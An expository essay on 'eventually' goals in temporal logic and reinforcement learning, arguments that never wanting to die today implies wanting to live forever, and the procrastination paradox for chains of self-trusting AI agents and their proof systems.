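The bounded goal therefore rules out any delay of more than k days. It is a safety property, because k + 1 days without X are enough to violate it. But the deadline must stay fixed. Someone who promises every morning to do X within a week can still put it off forever, although they will have broken the first promise after a week.

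A bound also makes C's conflict easier to derive. Suppose she wants a party within 30 days but, for today and each of the next 30 days, wants it not to be on that day. Finite agglomeration is then enough, because combining these 31 wants with her want for a party within 30 days gives a contradiction.

Often nobody knows the right k in advance, so Kupferman and colleagues introduced a "prompt eventually" operator, which requires only that some single k cover every history the system could produce. For a single history, this adds nothing to plain "eventually", because if X happens on day 5,000, k can be 5,000.

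The choice between "eventually" and "prompt eventually" matters when the delay depends on circumstances. Suppose C will hold the party on the first dry Saturday, which is certain to come but could be arbitrarily far off. Every possible history then includes a party, which satisfies plain "eventually", but no single bound k on the delay works for every history, so "prompt eventually" fails. A promise to hold the party by 2090, whatever the weather, would satisfy both.

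Kupferman and colleagues also describe a case in which the gap disappears. Suppose a system has finitely many states, and X, a simple fact about its current state, eventually becomes true in every run. Then X becomes true within as many steps as there are states. In a run that took longer, the system would visit some state twice before X became true, so it could repeat the steps between those visits forever and X would never become true. So if an agent with limited memory in a limited environment is certain to act eventually, there is a limit on how long it might wait.

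This reasoning doesn't extend to every goal. For example, a lamp might start on and be able to stay on for any length of time, but also be able to go off for one step and then come back on forever. In every run, there is some point from which the lamp is always on. But no fixed number of steps k limits the wait for that point, because the lamp could stay on for k steps before going off.

### Why discounted reward doesn't express "eventually"

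An agent whose goal is "eventually have a party" values a party tomorrow and a party in a thousand years equally, and prefers either to no party. If the agent discounts the future, the distant party is worth almost nothing to it.

Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, add discounted operators to temporal logic while keeping the ordinary ones. With a discounted operator, "eventually X" can have a lower value the longer X takes. They point out that an earlier logic, which discounted every operator, could not express plain "eventually", because the values of late events tend to 0. They don't think bounded goals are an adequate substitute for discounting, because a bound divides the future into a few zones, whereas the difference between near and far is a matter of degree.

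The mismatch affects decisions when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one route has a 50% chance of reaching a goal at the next step and otherwise never reaches it. Another has a 1% chance of reaching it at each step, so arrival is eventually certain. An agent that cares only whether it arrives should take the slow route. An agent that values arrival at step k at δᵏ may choose differently. With δ = 0.9, the fast route is worth 0.45 and the slow one about 0.08, so the agent takes the fast route. With δ = 0.99, the slow route is worth slightly more, 0.497 against 0.495. But if its chance of arrival at each step falls to 0.1%, the slow route is worth only 0.09, and the agent takes the fast one again.

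Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted reward scheme picks out the best way to reach a goal for every possible set of probabilities, even if the rewards depend on the whole history. Their proof also compares a quick but uncertain route with a slow but certain one.

They showed that averaging rewards over the long run does work. If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step after it reaches the goal, its long-run average is 1 whether it arrives on day 5 or day 5,000, and 0 if it never arrives. This captures "eventually" exactly, but gives the agent no reason to hurry.

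The policy with the highest discounted reward can sometimes also have the best chance of satisfying a temporal-logic goal. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves this for a particular kind of reward, under an added assumption.

Goals that only require something to happen "eventually" are also hard to learn to achieve. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act in an unfamiliar environment. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, imagine two environments with the same two actions. In one, the first action has a small probability p of reaching the goal, and the second has the same probability of leading to a dead end. In the other, the actions are swapped. Until the program reaches the goal or a dead end, it can't tell which environment it is in.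 If p is one in a million, it has at most about a 0.1% chance of finding out in 1,000 tries. For any number of tries, p could be so small that the program would probably still not find out.

Yang and colleagues proved that a program can guarantee a nearly optimal result, with high probability and after a limited number of tries, only for goals whose success or failure is always settled within a fixed number of steps. This condition allows goals of the form "within k steps" but excludes "eventually".

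Discounting makes the guarantee possible again because it changes the goal. With δ = 0.9, roughly the first 44 steps determine the value of Alur and colleagues' discounted formulas to within 0.01, so a program can ignore the rest. This property is called continuity at infinity, and plain "eventually" lacks it. As a party moves further into the future, the history matches "never" on more and more days, but "eventually a party" stays fully true unless there is no party at all. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that several earlier methods used substitutes for temporal-logic goals, which match the originals only in a limit that no program can reach.

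The newest methods learn plain "eventually" directly but have a weaker guarantee. The program in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) runs in stages. Each stage uses a guess for the probability of the rarest event, starting at 1/2 and halving each time. With probability 1, there is some stage after which the program produces only optimal policies, but that stage depends on the environment's unknown probabilities, so nobody can say in advance which it will be.

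Palasamudram and colleagues also had to handle loops in which an agent can stay forever. In their example, two states lead to each other and neither is the goal. The program starts with a lower estimate of 0 and an upper estimate of 1 for the chance of reaching the goal from each state, and updates them by looking one step ahead. The estimates never change, because each state's new estimates are the other state's old ones. The upper estimate is like the statement Z, which could be true every day because it was true the next day. The program solves this by treating the whole loop as a single state.

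Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, start from environments that have no such loops, to which the same method can reduce others. They prove that a standard learning algorithm then finds the best policy in the limit without discounting. The usual proof needs a discount factor below 1 to make errors shrink, but theirs uses the expected time until the agent reaches an end state, which is finite only because the agent can't wait forever.

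## If you never want to die today, must you want to live forever?

Agent C's desires about her party have the same structure as a common attitude to death. Many people accept that they will die someday, and some would refuse to live forever, but on any given day they don't want to die that day. According to a well-known argument, this attitude is unstable, because anyone who never wants to die today must want to live forever.

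### Two versions of the argument

The philosopher Thomas Nagel (1986), in *The view from nowhere*, assumes that death is final and calls it a great curse. Given a simple choice between dying in five minutes and living for another week, he would always choose the week. He concludes "by a version of mathematical induction" that he would be glad to live forever. He allows an exception for a death that would prevent something even worse.

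A shorter version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Harry tells Dumbledore that he wants to live one more day and that tomorrow he will still want to live one more day. He concludes, by "proof by induction on the positive integers", that he wants to live forever.

Cranefly, a reader who discussed the passage on LessWrong, reports that Yudkowsky presented the argument as a joke, but thinks Harry means it because everything he says around it is sincere. Another reader, jmmcd, whose reply appears in *All of Cranefly's Comments + Replies*, thinks Harry is neither joking nor offering a literal proof, but wants Dumbledore to stop picturing death as far off and imagine welcoming it one day when he hadn't the day before.

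Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion. He has written that he loves life with no upper limit, but he treats this as a basic preference and doesn't derive it from what he wants each day.

### The premises

We can number the days 0, 1, 2 and so on, starting today. Let's say a person passes day n if, on that day, she prefers living one more day to dying. The argument has three premises.

- **Start:** she passes day 0.
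- **Step:** for every n, if she passes day n, she also passes day n + 1.
- **Final move:** if she passes every day, she wants to live forever.

The start and the step together imply, by ordinary mathematical induction, that she passes every day. But this only proves something about each day, not about "forever", because forever isn't one of the days.

Harry leaves out most of the step, since he mentions only today and tomorrow. Nagel may not need the step. If "always" means that he would take the extra week whenever he had the choice, he has already assumed that he would pass every time, so he doesn't need induction to prove it. His argument then depends entirely on the final move.

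It also matters that each extension is a full week. Suppose someone could have one more week, then half a week, then a quarter, and so on. She could accept every extension and still be dead within two weeks.

The induction starts from a wish to go on living, which most people seem to have, but choosing to live isn't quite the same as wanting to. Someone who thinks it wrong to choose death would take the extra week even if she wouldn't mind dying in her sleep that night. Some very old people may be equally content to wake up tomorrow or not. The induction can't start for them because they don't prefer to live, though we might infer from their choices that they do.

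### Will every later day be worth having?

In a 1973 article about a play by Karel Čapek, the philosopher Bernard Williams had already given a reason to doubt the step. An elixir has kept the play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, alive for about 350 years, and she has become bored, cold and indifferent. She could take the elixir again, but she welcomes death instead.

The philosopher A. W. Moore explains in *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?* (2019) that Williams thought any endless life would eventually become unbearable. If it changed too much, it would become a different person's life, and if it changed too little, the person living it would lose interest. Williams didn't think any life could avoid both problems forever.

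If Williams was right, everyone who lives long enough will reach a day when the step fails. Nagel wondered in reply whether Williams was simply more easily bored than he was. Moore agrees that the dispute may be partly a matter of temperament, but thinks other people can still challenge Nagel's argument because it is more than a report of his own tastes.

Pereira and Timmerman distinguish the stronger claim among Williams's followers, that an immortal life would necessarily be bad for creatures like us, from the weaker claim that we have no self-interested reason to live one. Tsuruta, however, concludes in *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* that an immortal life can be desirable. Even if it can, the step from never wanting to die today to wanting to live forever requires this particular person to want every later day of her life.

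The philosopher A. G. Gorman defends the middle position that some people with special psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. If Gorman is right, the step might be true of Nagel, but he would have no good reason to believe it.

Cranefly makes a similar objection to Harry, who normally bases his beliefs on probabilities. To know that he will pass every day, Harry would have to be certain that nothing in an endless series of unknown experiences could change his mind. Being almost certain about each day isn't enough. Suppose that every day he has a 1 in 100,000 chance of ceasing to want to live. The chance that he still wants to live is about 69% after 100 years and 2.6% after 1,000 years, and it keeps falling towards zero.

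A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *The Lifespan Dilemma* makes the same point with a much smaller risk. If a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing to die every ten billion years, she will almost certainly choose to die eventually, provided she could otherwise live long enough.

Harry could avoid this result if his daily risk of changing his mind fell quickly enough. If it were 1/4 on the first day, 1/9 on the second, 1/16 on the third and so on, he would have an even chance of never changing it. Williams expected people to grow less attached to life over the centuries, though perhaps some would grow more attached.

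For people with ordinary lifespans, declining health is a more familiar reason to doubt the step. Defenders of the induction sometimes reply that death is different from other things people put off. A teenager who doesn't want to leave home today can foresee finishing school, earning a living and wanting to leave. A contented retiree, they argue, foresees nothing that would make her want to die. A disaster could change her mind, but it would come as a surprise, so she has no reason to expect the change.

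But retirees do know their health and memory are likely to get worse. Some decide in advance that they wouldn't want to live past a certain point, for example when they can no longer remember their children's names. They may be sure they will reach that point and still not want to die today.

This objection applies to people who age, but it doesn't apply in Moore's version of the elixir story, where anyone who takes the elixir can stay as healthy as a twenty-year-old forever. In that version, only something like the boredom Williams describes could make the step fail.

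Dumbledore rejects the step as well. He wouldn't mind living to 150, but he thinks 200 years would be too much. Harry replies that if people normally lived for 400 years, dying at 200 would seem as premature as dying at 80 does now. Harry is right that our ideas about when we will have had enough may depend on what we are used to, but this doesn't show that we would never have had enough.

### One more day

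Defenders of the step may also ask on which day the person would stop wanting to live. It seems odd to want to live on Monday and want to die on Tuesday when hardly anything has changed.

The same reasoning produces the sorites paradox. One grain of sand isn't a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that no amount of sand is a heap, which is false.

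Suppose a person's enjoyment of life starts at 100 and falls by 0.01 a day, and she wants another day as long as her enjoyment is above 0. She never notices any difference between one day and the next, but she wants another day on day 9,999 and doesn't on day 10,000, about 27 years from now. So wanting another day today doesn't always mean she will want another tomorrow, although the inference fails only once in those 27 years.

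We can also use the step in reverse. If everyone who wants to live today must want to live tomorrow, then anyone who won't want to live tomorrow can't want to live today. Someone certain that she wouldn't want another day after a thousand years of severe pain could then reason back, one day at a time, and conclude that she doesn't want to live now. The step would therefore prove too much, unless she is also certain that no such day will come.

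In real life the boundary is often vague, and there may be no fact about exactly which day she stops wanting to go on living. People who choose a condition in advance, such as forgetting their children's names, draw a line where there was no obvious one. Similarly, an extra metre never seems to make a walk too long, but everyone stops somewhere.

But not every argument with this form is a sorites. Every whole number is followed by another, however far we count. Similarly, if each new week were as good as the one before, nothing would accumulate to give her a reason to stop. Whether Nagel's argument is more like counting or more like a sorites depends on whether anything, such as boredom or illness, builds up over the weeks.

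### What she wants now and what she will want later

The induction is about what a person will prefer on each future day, but its conclusion is about what she wants now. Suppose she predicts that at 95 she will be badly confused but will still want, each day, to live one more day. She may prefer now not to live that long. If her prediction is right, the inductive step holds for those years, but that doesn't give her a desire now to live through them.

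In that case she would disagree with her later self about the same days, so her preferences would be dynamically inconsistent. Nagel doesn't discuss this possibility. He needs to assume that his present and future selves agree in order to infer what he wants now from what he predicts he will choose later.

Nagel's choice also comes up repeatedly, whereas in Moore's version the elixir is irreversible and suicide isn't an option. The play is closer to Nagel's version, because Makropulos can decide whether to take the elixir again. One of Nagel's critics argues that choosing repeatedly might well be less desirable than choosing once. For instance, someone who had to renew her life every week would have to think about her death every week.

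An advantage of choosing each week whether to go on living is that you can stop if your life turns bad. Suppose a good week is worth 1 to someone, being dead is worth 0, and her weekly discount factor is 0.99. After each good week there is a 1% chance that her life turns bad permanently, making every later week worth −2.

If she can decide each week whether to go on living, she will do so as long as life is good, and her prospects are worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. If she has to commit to living forever, they are worth about −49. So she should refuse the irreversible elixir, even though she should take another week whenever life is good. She discounts exponentially throughout and hasn't changed her mind about anything.

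This person wouldn't put off dying every week, because she would stop if her life turned bad. She wants another week today and expects to want another next week, but that is far from wanting to live forever. After another week she could still choose to die, and living forever would take away that choice.

### From every day to forever

Suppose that every day a person will choose not to die that day. She will then live forever unless something else kills her. Moore accepts this but denies that she must be glad about it. She might never want the next five minutes to be her last and still be appalled at the thought of living forever, perhaps because she believes that the certainty of death gives life its urgency and meaning. Moore therefore sees no conflict between agreeing with Nagel that death is a great curse and preferring a mortal life to an immortal one.

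Harry argues that there is no such middle position. He tells Dumbledore that anyone who doesn't want to die wants to live forever, because everyone has to do one or the other. Everyone will either die or live forever, but people needn't want either. Dumbledore says that he would neither hasten his death nor refuse it when it comes. Someone who doesn't want to die today can also still want to die on some other day.

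The last step also changes the scope of "wants", as with C's party. To get from a want about each day to a want never to die, she would need countable agglomeration, which combines infinitely many wants at once.

The critic who doubts that repeated choices are better also finds Nagel's induction premise implausible, and thinks ordinary people may have wants that are consistent with one another but can't all come true. C's wants fit this description if consistency means that any finite number of them could be satisfied together.

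*The Lifespan Dilemma* shows how a finite chain of attractive choices can also end badly. Someone begins with an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and otherwise dies within an hour. She can extend her potential lifespan from N years to 10^N years if she pays a penny and lets her chance of survival be multiplied by 0.999999. She can then repeat the trade as often as she likes without paying another penny. After about 2.3 billion trades, she has only a 1 in 10^1000 chance of surviving the hour, and she gladly pays another penny to return to where she started.

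Yudkowsky's essay makes clear that anyone who rejects the end of this path must reject at least one step on it. This follows if her preferences are transitive, so that if she prefers a to b and b to c, she prefers a to c. If she prefers every gamble to the one before it, she must prefer the last gamble to the first.

The same reasoning applies to part of Nagel's argument. If, for every n, someone today prefers living n + 1 more weeks to living n, she must prefer a million more weeks to one. But no finite number of weeks adds up to living forever, so she can reject immortality without giving up any of those preferences. Yudkowsky draws the same distinction and credits the novelist Greg Egan with the remark that immortality isn't living for a very long time and then dying.

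### What exponential discounting adds

Let X be the death of a person who accepts dying eventually but not today. If she resembled Agent A, she would want on Monday to die on Tuesday, then change her mind on Tuesday. Few people who accept that they will die have that attitude. Even on Monday, most of them don't want to die on Tuesday.

If she expects to want death only after her health has failed, her case is the harmless one. She is like the tired swimmer, who wants to swim once she has rested. Suppose this year is worth 30 to her, next year 29, and so on, falling by 1 each year and eventually going below 0. Her best choice is to live for 30 more years, or equally for 31, since the 31st is worth 0. This is true whatever her discount factor, because discounting makes a good year count for less but never makes it bad.

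Moore's example fits either Agent B or Agent C. She is like B if she has compared whole lives, prefers a later death to an earlier one whatever the date, and ranks living forever last. She is like C if she only wants not to die on any given day and not to live forever. Most people are probably closer to C, since they seldom compare a life of 10,000 years with one of 10,001.

Exponential discounting makes Nagel's argument stronger in two places. Suppose that being alive on day t is worth u_t and being dead is worth 0. Living for n days, from day 0 to day n − 1, is then worth

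V(n) = u₀ + δ·u₁ + … + δⁿ⁻¹·uₙ₋₁.

On day n, she prefers one more day to dying at once if uₙ is positive. Today, she prefers living for n + 1 days to living for n if δⁿ·uₙ is positive, which is the same condition because δⁿ is positive. So if she knows what she will prefer on each future day, she also knows how she should rank those lifespans now.

Discounting also justifies the final step. If every day has positive value, V(n) rises with each extra day. If there is also a fixed amount that no day's value exceeds, V(n) approaches a finite limit. This limit is the value of living forever, and it is greater than the value of any finite life. With u = 1 every day and δ = 0.9, ten days are worth about 6.5, a hundred days about 9.9997, and living forever exactly 10.

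An exponential discounter of this kind who never wants to die today must therefore prefer living forever. But her preference may be very weak. In this example, living forever is worth only 0.0003 more to her than living for a hundred days.

Moore's person avoids this conclusion by rejecting the sum's assumption that u, the value of a day, depends only on what happens that day. If she thinks life has no value without death, a year's value also depends on whether her life will ever end. Suppose a year is worth 1 to her if it belongs to a life that will end and 0 if it doesn't, and her yearly discount factor is 0.99. Eighty more years are then worth about 55.2, eighty-one are worth about 55.7, and living forever is worth 0.

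She is a version of Agent B because she always prefers a later death to an earlier one, and no outcome is worse to her than living forever. Her weights are exponential, but continuity at infinity fails. A life that ends after a million years is worth almost 100 to her, while one that never ends is worth 0, even if the two lives are identical for the first million years.

Discounting does not show that every future day will be worth living. The values u_t are inputs to the model, and Williams and Nagel disagree about what those values would be.

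## Can a chain of agents that trust each other defer forever?

Nagel's argument is about one person who faces the same choice every week, whereas the procrastination paradox is about an endless line of agents who each face it once. The agents all want the same thing to happen and none changes its mind, yet it never happens.

Time has infinitely many steps, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, with one agent at each step. Each agent can press a button or not, and gets a utility of 1 if it or any later agent presses, and 0 otherwise. Pressing does not reduce an agent's utility, and an early press is worth no more than a late one.

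Each agent leaves the button alone if it can prove that a later agent will press it, and otherwise presses it itself. So an agent skips the press only when it has a proof that it will get 1 anyway. Now suppose each agent trusts the next one's proofs, meaning that it believes whatever the next agent can prove. Agent 0 can then reason as follows.

1. Agent 1 follows the rule, so it will either press or have a proof that a later agent will press.
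2. If agent 1 has such a proof, the conclusion is true, so a later agent will press.
3. Either way, some agent after agent 0 will press.

Agent 0 now has the proof it needs, so it doesn't press the button. Agent 1 can reason the same way about agent 2, and every later agent can do the same about its successor. No agent ever presses the button, so they all get 0.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a version with a single agent. If the agent doesn't press, its source code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. They were studying how an AI system could check that a new version of itself, or a successor it builds, would be safe. Like agent 0, such a system has to rely on reasoning it hasn't done yet.

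### One goal and a false belief

Until someone presses, every agent values a future with a press at 1 and a future without one at 0. Agent A would give something up to bind her later self, whose preferences will differ from hers, but agent 0 would give up nothing to bind agent 1, because it shares agent 1's preferences and thinks a press is certain.

Every agent also passes the now-or-never test. With only ten agents, the tenth would press the button because it could not prove that a later one would. The other nine would be right to leave it to the tenth.

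In the endless chain, agent 0 thinks that leaving the button alone is worth 1 when it is really worth 0. If it knew that no later agent would press the button, it would press it immediately. The agents never press because each wrongly believes that a successor will.

However, the agents couldn't all follow the rule if their beliefs were correct. If every agent knew what the later ones would do, the rule would amount to "press exactly if no later agent will". If agent 5 presses, then nobody after agent 5 does. That means nobody after agent 6 presses either, so agent 6 should press, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to every other agent, so nobody can press. But if nobody ever presses, every agent should, which is also a contradiction.

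Halpern and Moses (2018; first presented in 1998) describe this problem in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*, with a program for sending messages. A sender has to get one bit to a receiver, and every message arrives within five rounds. To avoid unnecessary messages, the program tells the sender to do nothing if it knows that the receiver will eventually get the bit, and otherwise to send it. If the sender is going to send the bit, it knows the bit will arrive, so the program tells it to do nothing, but if it is never going to send the bit, the program tells it to send. The program appeared in a draft of a book that Halpern and Moses wrote with two colleagues, and they took several months to notice that it was impossible to follow.

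*Yablo's Button*, a puzzle in *Counterfactuals, Infinity and Paradox*, reverses the chain so that it has no first day. Each day, a man should press a button if he has never pressed it before, and decline otherwise. If he presses on some day, he must have declined every day before, so he should have pressed the previous day. If he never presses, he should press every day.

The agents with the button avoid this contradiction only because they rely on proof, and a proof that starts from a false axiom can have a false conclusion.

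### Theories that vouch for each other

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms together with everything that follows from them. It is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can also prove false statements.

Peano arithmetic (PA), the usual list of axioms for the whole numbers, provides an example. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that PA can't prove its own consistency, so adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA doesn't produce a contradiction.

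*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) shows why consistency alone doesn't make a theory safe for an agent to rely on. It proposes that agents reason about which statements are "assertible", and lets them prove that whatever their own system proves is assertible. But an agent that started from PA plus "PA is inconsistent", a theory that is consistent if PA is, could prove that "0 = 1" is assertible.

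A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. The standard model of arithmetic contains just 0, 1, 2 and so on. A nonstandard model also contains extra "numbers" larger than all of these. According to the unsound theory, some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. No ordinary number does, so in any model of that theory the number is one of the extra ones. The "proof" it encodes isn't a finite list of steps that anyone could write out.

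No formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the ordinary numbers in a nonstandard model, a fact that comes up in *A Conversation about Nonstandard Models of Peano Arithmetic* (Baez and Weiss, 2019). Such a formula would be true of 0, and of n + 1 whenever it was true of n. By induction it would then be true of every number in the model, including the extra ones. So we can't add an axiom saying that only ordinary numbers count.

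*The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky's note from a 2013 workshop, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves that the next one is sound, then all of them have only nonstandard models. This means that every theory in the series proves something false about the ordinary natural numbers.

We can prove this with the button. Let agent i use the i-th theory, and suppose arithmetic can describe the series, as it can for any series that a computer could list. Then agent i's three-step argument is a valid proof in the i-th theory that a later agent presses, so agent i doesn't press. Since this is true for every i, nobody presses, and each theory has proved a falsehood.

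For each particular agent, Agent 0's theory can also prove that the agent doesn't press. For agent 7, it only has to go through agent 7's own proof. Yet the theory implies that some agent presses, so it is ω-inconsistent. In every model of the theory, the agent that presses has a number larger than every ordinary number, which is what pressing at a nonstandard time means. The chain contains no such agent, so that time never comes, like the extra day at the end of Agent C's calendar.

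The agents may never discover their mistake. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already built a series of theories that support each other in this way. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, points out that those theories are consistent but unsound, so an agent using one of them would never derive a contradiction. After a thousand steps without a press, agent 1,000 would have as good a proof of a later press as agent 0 had.

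The paradox matters even though no real chain of agents is infinite, because agent 0's proof is already wrong at the first step. If all the agents expected the chain to go on forever and it unexpectedly ended after a thousand steps, none of them would have pressed the button.

### Agents that can't trust their successors

The series of theories was an attempt to get around a limit on self-trust. The simplest plan would be for every agent to use one theory that proves its own soundness. Such a theory would prove its own consistency, and Gödel showed that a theory of this kind can do that only if it is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also cite a stronger result, Löb's theorem: for any statement S, a theory that proves "if S is provable in this theory, then S is true" also proves S.

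Suppose instead that all the agents use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which mathematicians generally believe are consistent. Agent 0 can't prove that agent 1's proofs have true conclusions, so the three-step argument fails at step 2 and agent 0 presses. All the later agents would press too, but agent 0 can't prove that.

But such an agent can't approve even an obviously safe new version of itself if the new version also relies on proofs in ZFC. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle, and they see it as what prevents the procrastination paradox in ZFC. They warn that any way of removing the obstacle might bring the paradox back.

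Distrust helps here only because the agents press by default. Suppose instead that each agent waits unless it can prove that no later agent will press. If agent 0 had such a proof, agent 1 could use it to prove that nobody after agent 1 would press. Agent 1 would then press, making agent 0's conclusion false. A sound theory proves nothing false, so no agent ever has such a proof. They all wait forever, and it is true that no later agent will press, but none of them can prove it.

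A similar difficulty affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that doing so is better than not doing so. Fallenstein and Soares explain that the machine can't rule out that its proof system is inconsistent. If it were inconsistent, the machine might later "prove" that it should adopt a plan that happened to be the best possible, so it can't prove that any change made now is strictly better than staying as it is.

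An agent might be able to trust itself in a more limited way. *Self-referential theories* (2020) describes a result by the logician Timothy Carlson about idealized machines that know only truths. Under certain assumptions, such a machine can't know both that it is truthful and exactly what its code is, but Carlson proved that it can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which. This doesn't obviously help an agent with a button, because a machine that doesn't know its own code can't recognize a copy of itself by reading the copy's code.

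### An oracle that gives probabilities

Using probabilities in place of proofs does not necessarily avoid the paradox. According to Fallenstein and Soares, Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a probabilistic logic to get around the Löbian obstacle, but the paradox reappeared in almost the same form. A simpler version of the paradox arises with reflective oracles, which grew out of that logic.

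A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" It answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may give either answer, possibly at random. Programs can ask the oracle about themselves, and its freedom in the equal case prevents contradictions. For example, a program might ask whether it outputs 1 more than half the time, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. The oracle can answer yes or no with equal probability, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time and either answer is allowed.

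For the button, each agent i has two programs:

- **Aᵢ, "presses now"**, outputs 1 if agent i presses. It asks the oracle about Bᵢ₊₁. If Bᵢ₊₁ has a probability below 1 of outputting 1, agent i must press. If the probability is exactly 1, the agent may do either.
- **Bᵢ, "pressed now or later"**, is meant to output 1 if agent i or a later agent presses. It outputs 1 if Aᵢ does or Bᵢ₊₁ does.

Bᵢ uses the oracle to output 1 with the right probability, because running Bᵢ₊₁ would mean running Bᵢ₊₂ and so on, which might never end. It first tosses a coin. On heads, it outputs 1 if the oracle puts the probability above 1/2, and 0 if not. On tails, it asks the oracle about 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the last answer, and tosses again. It needs two tosses on average.

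Suppose some Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability below 1. The probability for Bᵢ₊₁ can't be higher, so it is also below 1. Agent i must then press, so Bᵢ outputs 1 with probability 1, which contradicts the assumption. So every B program outputs 1 with probability 1.

That leaves every agent free to do nothing, so it is consistent for none of them to press the button. Each B program outputs 1 because the next one does, just as the statement Z in temporal logic could be true every day because it was true the next day. The oracle's answers about the programs are all correct, but it is a mistake to treat Bᵢ's output as information about the button. It would be equally consistent for every agent to press, and the definitions don't determine which happens.

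### Making an early press better

With discounting, pressing now and pressing later are no longer equally good. Suppose a press k steps away is worth 0.9ᵏ to an agent. Pressing now is worth 1, and leaving the button to others is worth at most 0.9, whatever the agent believes about them, so Agent 0 presses.

Discounting also stops a false belief from being passed down the chain forever. Suppose nobody will press the button, but agent 0 values leaving it to others at 0.5. Agent 1 would then have to value the same future at 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56, and agent 2 at about 0.62. By agent 7 the value would have to be about 1.05, but no future can be worth more than 1.

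The agents can still hand a task over when that helps. Suppose there can be only one attempt at pressing, which succeeds with probability 0.8 if agent 0 makes it, 0.95 if agent 1 does and 1 if a later agent does. For agent 0, trying now is worth 0.8 and leaving the attempt to agent 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so it waits. For agent 1, trying now is worth 0.95 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so it presses.

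Discounting also makes trust easier for a formal reason. Fallenstein constructed an infinite series of sound theories in which each theory proves only that the next is consistent. The n-th theory is PA plus the axiom that the next theory is consistent if the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. A computer can check this condition for any given n, so the theory can prove that the next one is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, all these theories are sound.

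If an agent knows that its successor's theory is consistent, it can trust that theory's proofs that something will never happen. Suppose the successor proves that it will never destroy the world, but it will do so at step 500. A finite calculation could show what happens at step 500, so the theory could also prove that the successor destroys the world then, which would make the theory inconsistent. But no finite calculation can refute the claim that someone will eventually press the button. The series therefore justifies trusting a successor about safety properties, but not about liveness properties such as "the button is eventually pressed".

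Fallenstein and Soares use discounting to put a goal in a form that this series can handle. They consider the claim that a plan's total discounted reward is at least as high as the default's. If the claim is false, finitely many steps are enough to show it, because by then the default has earned more than the plan could earn even with the highest possible reward at every remaining step. An agent can therefore accept a successor's proof of such a claim, and can keep handing over to new successors indefinitely.

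Discounting changes the agents' goal, because discounted reward can favour a quick but uncertain press over a slower but certain one. It also doesn't prevent endless deferral if the value of a press grows quickly enough, as with Agent B's bottle.

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes that every change a program makes to itself should carry a proof. Amin thinks progress in software verification and large language models makes the idea worth revisiting. A proof that no change will ever break a given rule concerns a safety property. A proof that some later version will finish a job is harder to rely on if it depends on what that version will prove.

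### Successors that might fail

Real successors aren't perfectly reliable, which can also break the tie. Suppose the agents don't discount, but each handover has a 1% chance of ending the chain, perhaps because the next agent breaks down and nobody replaces it. Pressing now is worth 1, leaving the button to the next agent is worth 0.99, and leaving it to an agent 100 steps away is worth about 0.37. The risk works like a discount factor of 0.99, so agent 0 presses. Even a one-in-a-billion risk would be enough, because waiting has no benefit.

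The paradox returns if a later agent can always try again after a failed press. Suppose each agent that tries to press the button has a 1% chance of failing. The chance that ten agents in a row fail is 1 in 10²⁰, and the chance that infinitely many all fail is 0. So if agent 0 thinks the others will try, it loses nothing by leaving the button to them.

The opposite mistake, pressing when the agent meant to wait, would solve the problem. If each waiting agent has a 1% chance of making it, the chance of a press within 1,000 steps is about 99.996%.

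Since the agents all reason alike, it may be more natural to doubt all of them at once. If agent 0 thinks there is a 1% chance that no later agent will ever press the button, leaving it alone is worth 0.99 and pressing it is worth 1. Agent 0 has good reason for this doubt, because it can see that the argument for leaving the button alone applies equally well to every later agent.

But this solution gives up the full trust that the chain was meant to have. An agent with a 1% doubt about its successor will hand over a task only if the successor would do it at least about 1% better. If each handover carries a separate 1% risk, the chance of success falls to about half after 69 handovers.

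### A chain that has to end

Another solution is to let each agent hand over only to an agent lower in a well-founded order, which is an order with no endless descending chains. A countdown is the simplest example. In a scheme that Fallenstein and Soares discuss, T₀ is ZFC, T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same about T₁, and so on.

An agent that uses T₇ can leave the button to one that uses T₆, which can leave it to one that uses T₅. The agent that uses T₀ has no weaker theory to hand over to, so it presses. The earlier agents use the same three-step argument as before, but this time its conclusion is true because the chain has a last agent, where backward induction can start.

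This works well for a one-time task. It works badly for a task that always needs another successor, such as guarding nuclear waste, because after seven handovers no agent can justify another. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it.

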